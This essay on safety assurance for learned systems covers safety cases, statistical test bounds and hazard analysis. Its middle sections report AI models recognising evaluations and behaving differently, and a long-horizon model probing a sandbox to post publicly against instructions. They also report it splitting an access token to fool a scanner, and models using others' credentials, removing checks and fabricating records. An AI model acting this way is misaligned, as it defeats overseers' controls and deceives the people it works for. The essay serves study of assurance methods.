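# Systematic and ad hoc approaches to safety assurance for learned systems

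## What has to be assured, and the two ways of going about it

Safety assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers have done it for decades on aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and oil platforms, where a failure can kill people. A nuclear plant, for example, always carries some chance of a radiological spill, so its operators and regulators have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and somebody then has to show that the plant stays within that limit.

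Safety assurance now also has to cover learned systems, such as pedestrian detectors in cars and general-purpose language models. Their behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Developers mostly judge these systems by testing them and looking at the results. Safety engineers want a stricter process, in which the developer first identifies how the system could do harm, then states what must be true for it to be acceptably safe, and supports each statement with evidence in an argument that outsiders can challenge.

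### Hazard and risk in a car that brakes by itself

A simple example is a car that brakes by itself when a learned detector reports a pedestrian. The car is invented, and simpler than any on sale. Its detector is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers were set by training on street scenes in which people had marked the pedestrians. The detector receives images from a camera behind the windscreen. If it reports someone ahead, an ordinary hand-written program works out from speed and distance whether a collision is close, and commands the brakes if it is. A human drives the rest of the time. The car can hurt people by failing to brake for a pedestrian, or by braking hard when no pedestrian is there and a lorry is close behind.

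A hazard is a state of the system that, in some conditions of its surroundings, leads to a loss. This definition comes from a handbook by the safety engineers Leveson and Thomas. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) contrasts it with an older habit of looking for harm mainly in broken components. In the braking example, one hazard is that the car is approaching a pedestrian fast with its brakes off. Whether this leads to a loss depends on the surroundings, since the pedestrian may jump clear or the driver may look up in time. The hazard can arise even when no component is broken, because the camera, the network and the brakes can all work as built while the detector misses a man in a dark coat.

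*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Failing to detect a pedestrian may be rare but deadly, while braking needlessly may be more common but is usually harmless. Ranking these two risks requires some estimate of both probability and severity for each.

A system can also do what its makers wanted and still be unsafe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates a system requirement, which expresses what the makers want, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm done in achieving it. In her example, the system requirement is that an automated car move into the right lane before a turn. The safety requirement forbids it to cross the lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a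 legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Khlaaf objects that AI developers often assume a system is safe because it meets its makers' intentions. If the braking car were tuned to stop for anything that might conceivably be a person, it would serve its purpose very well but endanger everyone behind it.

### Why learned systems strain the usual checks

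Conventional assurance starts from written requirements and checks the design and the code against them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical pattern. Engineers design the system to a precise specification. They look for hazards with set techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then break the claim that the whole system is safe into smaller claims about parts, procedures and operating conditions, and support those with design checks, test coverage and sometimes mathematical proof. The system gives the same output for the same input, and once it has passed, the justification holds until somebody changes the design.

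The hand-written half of the braking car's software fits this pattern well enough. An engineer can write down the time to collision at which the program must command full braking, and a colleague can find the line of code that does it. The detector fits badly because nobody can write a complete rule, in terms of pixels, for what a pedestrian looks like. A pedestrian might be a child half hidden by a parked van, somebody on crutches, or a person carrying a mattress. Engineers train a detector because they can't write such a rule. They use the marked images in place of a specification, but the images cover only some of the cases. Inspecting the trained network doesn't help much either, since a reviewer finds a great many numbers and no line of code for a particular case, such as a person on crutches.

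These problems are greater for general-purpose models. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers train them towards a low-level objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and only afterwards find out what they can do. Often there is no agreed right answer to score them against, so evaluators compare them with people or with older systems that nobody certified. When a company builds a product on another firm's model, that firm may also change the model without notice, and the product is then no longer the one the company assured.

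Methods borrowed from hardware do not solve the problem either. Khlaaf notes that those methods count random failures, which occur as parts wear out, and engineers know roughly how often that happens. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, until somebody changes the design. If the detector misses people in wheelchairs, it will miss them in every car that uses it, and a spare copy of the same detector would miss them too.

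The contrast is easy to overstate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety work already deals with probabilistic risk, human operators and equipment whose conditions of use change over time. But it has mostly been able to rely on a specification and a design that a competent outsider can read.

### Test-driven practice in 2026

Test-driven practice judges safety mainly by results from benchmarks, evaluations, red-teaming and trials, without a full argument for why those results show that the system is safe. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) use the most elaborate form of this practice.

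A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. For the pedestrian detector, the tasks might be street images kept out of training, and the score might be the share of pedestrians found. For a language model, the tasks might be hacking exercises or questions about dangerous biology. Red-teaming is less structured. People, and increasingly other models, attack the system to try to make it behave harmfully. In a staged release, a developer deals with the remaining uncertainty gradually, giving the model first to its own staff, then to selected outsiders, then to the public, and watching for trouble at each step. The carmaker's equivalent is a trial in one city with professional drivers at the wheel.

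Capability thresholds connect the test results to decisions. The frontier developers have published safety frameworks that name the levels of capability at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that neither that model nor any other developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

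*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that such thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk. Older industries define their thresholds in terms of risk itself. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Reaching a capability threshold shows that a harm is possible, but its likelihood also depends heavily on factors such as who would attempt it and what else stands in their way. A capability threshold therefore gives little guidance on how strong a safeguard needs to be.

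Many developers also reason about marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. Depending on the firm, the baseline may be human performance, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues worry that total risk could then rise unnoticed, because each release looks only slightly riskier than the last.

Test-driven practice is quick and allows comparison between models, and where nobody can predict what training will produce, testing is the main way to find out. The approach is weaker in how developers choose what to test. Mylius read the safety frameworks of four large developers and found workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no set method for identifying hazards. Those documents date from 2024 and 2025, and a company may do more than it publishes. Still, Ziosi and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most organisations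 do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate the objection with aircraft, arguing that an aeroplane is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft did not crash. This is a fair description of aviation, but the comparison depends on engineers knowing which decisions make the product safe, and that knowledge is limited for large learned models.

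### Where safety cases came from

The systematic approach centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the British government's AI Security Institute, names three ingredients: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Test-driven practice usually has evidence, such as a good benchmark score for the pedestrian detector, and often implies a claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe on city streets. It tends to lack the argument, which would have to explain, among many other things, why the benchmark images are a fair sample of those streets.

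The idea of a safety case developed in the British nuclear industry. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces it to the Windscale accident of the late 1950s, the country's most serious at a nuclear site, after which the government set up new safety regulations. The formal duty dates from the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, under which a plant needs a licence to operate. According to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), one of the standard licence conditions requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

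Other industries came to this approach after their own disasters. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough in England killed 28 people, and in 1976 there was a chemical accident at Seveso in Italy. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to write a safety report on their dangerous substances, the major accidents these could cause and the measures against them.

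The offshore oil industry was not part of this until 6 July 1988, when an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The government told Parliament it was Britain's most serious industrial accident in over 50 years (Hansard, 1990). Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each of their installations.

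The resulting regulations date from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993. According to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a report by the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the operator had to demonstrate in its case that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and measures to reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. After a transitional period ended in November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters without a case that HSE had accepted.

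These rules moved the burden of proof to the operator. Older regulations prescribed specific precautions, such as a British rule of 1965, cited by Wilkinson, that nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. A safety case regime sets the goal and leaves the operator to work out how to meet it, on the principle that whoever creates a risk must control it and knows the plant best. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator's account of how it keeps the plant safe becomes binding, and running the plant any other way is an offence.

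### The systematic alternative, task by task

Standards and textbooks divide the work differently, but the order is much the same everywhere.

The developer begins by defining how the system will be used. Khlaaf borrows a term from automated driving, the operational design domain, for the specific conditions in which the designers intend a system to behave properly. For the braking car, these might be paved city streets, speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, daylight or working street lamps, and no snow. Without such limits, nobody can say which dangers to consider. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have this problem because they have too many possible applications to assess.

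The next step is hazard analysis, a set procedure for finding hazards and their causes before they lead to an accident. The team then treats each hazard in a fixed order of preference, which Feakins and colleagues spell out. It eliminates the hazard if possible, and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe. It then records the remaining risk, and a named person either accepts it or pays for more protection. The makers of the braking car cannot eliminate needless braking, since any detector will sometimes report people who are not there. They could make it rarer by waiting for the detector to report a pedestrian in several images in a row, but the car would then brake later for real pedestrians, a trade-off that the detector's score alone does not show.

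The third task is to build the argument. Tests are used only at this stage, as evidence for claims that the hazard analysis has shown to matter. The next step is review. In the process that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the writer of a safety case hands it to a team whose job is to attack it, and that team either sends it back or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. The last step is monitoring, which is needed because an argument that was sound at release can stop being so, for example when electric scooters appear on the streets or an update changes the detector. The Health Foundation, a British charity that reviewed the use of safety cases in six industries, lists continued monitoring among the things a case typically has to demonstrate, alongside the identification of risks and the controls on them.

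### Two ends of a scale

Critics call the test-driven approach "ad hoc", which is unfair to evaluation teams who design their tests with great care, because the term suggests carelessness. The two approaches are also ends of a scale, and most real programmes sit somewhere between them. At one end, the maker of the braking car scores the detector on unseen images, drives some prototypes and sells the car if the results look good. At the other, every test exists to address an identified hazard. Aircraft makers test a great deal, including by firing birds into engines, and Feakins and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their frameworks. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, say that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct one for a frontier model.

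Having a safety case does not show how systematic a programme is. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft missed the risk of the fire that destroyed one aircraft and killed its crew of 14 in 2006. It was an example of what Haddon-Cave (2017) calls "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more creditable mixture of the systematic and ad hoc approaches. It argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The case sets out its claims in an explicit structure and identifies some of the ways the argument might fail. The evidence for the central claim is test-driven, consisting of the model's results on tasks meant to measure stealth and awareness of its own situation. Six outside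 reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reports their findings, rates it as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. But DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis or a description of the system with it, though the company may well have both internally. The reviewers therefore could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. They also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

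## What testing alone can show

Test results are most of the evidence that learned systems are safe, and they were the main support for the central claim in DeepMind's Gemini safety case. How much a series of passed tests can show depends partly on arithmetic that reliability engineers worked out decades ago and partly on how closely the tests resemble real use.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the maker of the braking car tests its detector on n street images, each containing a pedestrian, and the detector finds the pedestrian every time. Let p be the probability that it would miss the pedestrian in a random image from customers' future driving. If the test images are a random sample of that driving and the results are independent, the detector passes each test with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)^n.

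A poor detector can still pass by luck, so the tester has to decide how much luck to tolerate. The usual choice is 5%, meaning that a detector whose failure probability is at or above the limit should get through the whole run no more than one time in twenty. For that, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

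n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With a limit of p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the maker needs 299 passes in a row. With a limit of 0.0001, it needs about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, n is 3 divided by p, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests.

Engineers describe such a result as 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. This means that the method would pass a detector with a failure probability of p or higher at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular detector is below p also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before testing.

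A plan that allows one failure requires more tests. The chance of at most one failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), and for p = 0.01 this first drops below 5% at 473 tests. The maker has to choose this plan in advance. If it runs 299 tests, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 473, a detector that fails 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing, because it has two chances to pass. If the engineers retrain the detector to fix the failure, they have a new detector and must start counting again.

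The same reasoning works when testers expect a fair number of failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a learned component that recognises stop signs and must miss fewer than 0.2% of them. On 100,000 test images, a component exactly at that limit would miss about 200. To be 99.99% confident that the true miss rate is within the limit, testers can accept the component only if it misses fewer than 149.

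A limit on the failure rate per use can also allow many failures in total. If a chatbot answers a million requests a day and fails on one in 10,000, it fails 100 times a day.

### Failure rates too low to test for

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, applied the formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a test and each death as a failure. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. By the time of the report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles with no deaths. By the same formula, that record shows only that their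 rate was below about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human rate.

Testing also takes the fewest miles when the cars have a perfect record. If they kill people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% requires about 96 recorded deaths. That takes 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

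By the same arithmetic, a larger fleet of 2,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But a fleet of that size is closer to a commercial service than a test, and the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

Aviation has a much harder target, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this figure reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing at this level would take. If a flight computer has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average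 time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take over a million years on average to appear if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by measuring how fast a program improves during debugging and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of bug removal. If the trend held, the program would reach the aviation target once its programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In some large systems they cite, about a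 third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Another hope was that separate teams could write several versions of a program, which would then vote on each output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a million million runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. A carmaker that fitted two different pedestrian detectors should expect both to be more likely to miss a man in a dark coat at dusk. It would also struggle to measure the rate of joint failures by testing. If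 the detectors fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of continuous testing will most likely show no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for a system that has not yet failed. If an engineer starts with no useful knowledge about the system and then sees it run for t hours without failure, the engineer can put its chance of surviving a further s hours at t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving another thousand, and about one chance in a thousand of reaching a million in total.

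Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made far more simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the results then depend on whether the test equipment and the program that checks the outputs can be trusted. They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system, the claim and how much testing somebody will pay for. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

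Testing may be enough when the requirement is modest, or when testers can go much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing for their aviation target. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real use.

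### When the tests are not a sample of real use

All of these figures assume that the tests come from real use or statistically resemble it. Software engineers call the pattern of real use the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, knew of only two recent studies on testing learned components that explicitly accounted for it.

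They also distinguish testing to assess a system from testing to debug it. An assessor samples ordinary use and counts the failures, whereas a debugger searches for inputs that break the system. Red-teaming is a form of debugging, so a red team that makes a model misbehave in 30 of 1,000 attempts has not shown that the model fails ordinary users 3% of the time. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the zero-failure bound does not apply either, because the red team did not draw them at random from real use. Benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem, since their designers choose questions for difficulty or convenience. Test cases may also not be independent. A thousand rewordings of one question, or a thousand video frames of one pedestrian crossing a street, provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

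Developers can make some allowance for this mismatch. Kläs and colleagues suppose that their stop-sign recogniser was tested on samples from German roads, but that the car sometimes crosses into France or meets a redesigned sign. They have no data for those conditions, so they assume the component always fails there. If this happens in 0.05% of uses, the permitted failure rate within the tested conditions falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%. If 0.2% of uses fell outside the tested conditions, no test result could show that the component met its target. For a general-purpose model, it is hard to see how anyone would estimate that percentage.

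People also change how they use a system after it is released. Drivers who come to rely on automatic braking may watch the road less and get into dangerous situations they used to avoid. Some users of language models search for prompts that defeat the safeguards and share the ones that work. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't limit how often these users can succeed. Even someone guessing blindly, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts.

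The developer may change the system as well. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so only a long failure-free run after the fix restores confidence. They had in mind programmers correcting a particular fault, whereas retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the reason for retraining. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry forum post, blames training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Any tests the previous version had passed were no guide to how flattering the updated one would be.

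### Models that recognise a test

A pedestrian detector gives the same output for the same image whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may pick up clues that it is in a test and respond differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." More tests do not solve this problem, because thirty thousand passes would bound the failure rate in tests but not in real use.

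OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that after the company trained its model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task, the rate of these actions in its tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the apparent improvement might come from models getting better at recognising evaluations.

Evaluation awareness has since become common enough for researchers to measure it routinely. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neo Research had found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how reliably a model recognises evaluations and how easily models can recognise a given test.

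cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the system card, the safety document published with a model, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states go through transcripts of automated audits, and a judge then scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice. The figure was lower for earlier models, at 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or by how much, so a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down. The true share may also be higher, because Anthropic accepts that its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic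 flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (September 2026).

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt included an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But only the added line varied, so the large drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to explain unless the line had an effect.

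A larger study, published on 3 November 2026 by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in roughly similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, the models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet they heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

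The likely explanation is that the models misidentified the purpose of the test. When a model correctly identified the test as one of heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% when it mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample. Still, the result complicates any attempt to correct test scores for awareness, since the correction could be upward or downward.

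OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, adds that the models with better scores on this test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore still useful for comparing models, even though its scores were a poor estimate of how often the models would fail. Safety decisions often require a good estimate of that failure rate.

### What OpenAI's evaluations missed

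OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. After OpenAI gave a limited group of staff monitored access, the model did things that none of the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had caught.

In one case, staff had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it tried to follow the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. A sandbox meant to prevent outside access blocked it. Earlier models had given up when blocked, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its result publicly.

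In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the complete token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get past the scanner. Kumari notes that OpenAI's models also sought information about an evaluation in that summer's Hugging Face incident.

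OpenAI explains that its evaluations suited models that work for shorter periods. Each step in a long session could look acceptable even when the session as a whole was not. The zero-failure bound applies only to the population of tasks that the tests are drawn from. Long sessions were a different population, so running more of the same tests would not have helped much.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that watches the whole session and can stop it. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if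 it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

The account is candid, but OpenAI does not give the number of sessions or failures. Three thousand sessions without a serious evasion would put the rate of such evasions below about one in 1,000 for that kind of internal use, while thirty would put it only below about one in ten. The replay also used situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence about failures nobody has anticipated. *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi's reply to the report, praises the company for pausing and for telling the public, but argues that better safeguards do not remove a model's tendency to work around its restrictions to finish a task.

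### The case for testing

The same episode is also good evidence for testing, if testing includes trials in real use. Probably nobody at OpenAI would have predicted that the model might cut a password in half to fool a scanner. An analyst might well have listed the general danger that the model would act outside its sandbox, but somebody had to run the model to learn that it would, and how.

Adversarial testing can also reveal unexpected failures before release. OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. Infobae reports that these audits have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. A fixed set of tests is less likely to find new kinds of failure, but it is easy to repeat. A developer can run it on every new version to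 see immediately whether an old fault has returned, which is useful because retraining can bring old faults back.

OpenAI concluded in favour of iterative deployment, a staged release in which the developer fixes problems found with one group of users before widening access. It argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers need real use to find the rest, and need to be able to pause or roll back a release. This approach addresses several of the difficulties above, because the tasks are real and models seem much less likely to identify real use as a possible test. Developers can also turn each failure into a test for the next version, and OpenAI says that improving on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

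The approach works best for failures that are frequent enough to appear while the group is small, visible to the monitors, and possible to undo. A model can complete a thousand sessions with staff without a serious failure and still have a rate of one in 400, and the public may use it quite differently from staff. Failures can also be hard to undo. OpenAI quickly closed the model's unauthorised submission on GitHub, but several other entrants had already seen it and used its method in their own record-setting entries. This did no great harm because the secret was a faster way to train a small language model, but a leaked password or a recipe for a pathogen would be just as hard to take back.

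## Finding the hazards before choosing the tests

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its label for her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and with each change it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would move along her lane with the traffic.

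The software placed the woman squarely in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had set it to delay braking for one second in an emergency because they worried about false alarms. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than they allowed, and they had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert instead. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

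The system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. According to the NTSB, its design took no account of pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had been a fair and independent test of the same software, the zero-failure bound would have allowed a fatal crash rate of up to about one in 17,000 trips.

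Uber knew that people cross there. Its safety drivers told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians in the middle of a block, and the company trained them for it. In effect, the engineers had left this danger to the driver, while other decisions made the driver a weaker safeguard. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing camera. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Each decision had a reason, but Uber's test division had no safety department to consider them together. Hazard analysis is a way to consider such decisions together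 before anybody is hurt.

### Three older methods

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, engineers list the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the rest of the system, and usually its severity and likelihood. For the braking car, one entry might record that the camera's heater fails, the lens mists over and automatic braking stops working without the driver knowing. The engineers might then add a warning lamp. FMEA covers broken parts thoroughly, but it would have helped less in Tempe, where the sensors detected the woman in good time. A team might have listed a wrong label as a failure of the classifier, but the rule that discarded her tracking history each time the classifier relabeled her was working as designed, so there was no failure to list.

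Engineers build a fault tree by putting the accident at the top and working down to the events that could cause it. They join events with AND if all of them must happen and with OR if any one is enough. In a simple tree for the braking car, the car hits a pedestrian if the automatic braking does not act AND the driver does not brake. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the driver overlooks one in 100, multiplying the two gives one collision for every 100,000 pedestrians in the car's path.

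The multiplication is valid only if the two events are independent. The driver in Tempe spent 34% of the time the car was moving with her eyes down towards where she had put her phone. If a driver overlooks 34% of pedestrians, the answer becomes about one collision in 3,000. The NTSB also notes that people get worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more reliable, so a better detector could lead the driver to overlook more pedestrians. Engineers can add such influences to a fault tree, but the procedure gives little help in identifying them.

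A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from what the designers intend. A team goes through the plant section by section and applies set words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each intended flow, so that "no flow" in a cooling pipe leads them to discuss what would overheat. For the braking car, "no report" from the detector to the braking program would lead them to consider the missed pedestrian even if every part works as built, so HAZOP is better suited than FMEA to finding hazards that arise without a part failing. But the team is looking for departures from the design, and the one-second delay in Tempe was part of the design. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an AI coding agent and set HAZOP aside for a similar reason, which was that it assumes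 well-defined steps with a clear purpose.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace these gaps to a common assumption that engineers can take a system apart, study the pieces separately and combine the results. This works if the pieces behave the same alone as together and do not influence one another through feedback. They accept that this was close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment. One of their examples of where the assumption fails is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs reported a landing. The legs were expected to produce false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software engineers had also started that part of the program early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above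 the surface, although the sensors, the processor and the engines had all done what their designers expected.

### STPA on the braking car

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the four-step method that the handbook teaches, treats safety as a control problem. The analyst asks what keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits and how that control could be inadequate, rather than which part might break.

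The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, damage to the car or the leak of private data. For the braking car, one loss is death or injury to anyone on the road. Two hazards could lead to it: the car closes on a pedestrian with too little room to stop, or it brakes hard with another vehicle close behind. Leveson and Thomas insist that hazards describe the whole system. "Brake failure" is a cause, and a team that starts from it may overlook other causes of the same hazard. They also advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards.

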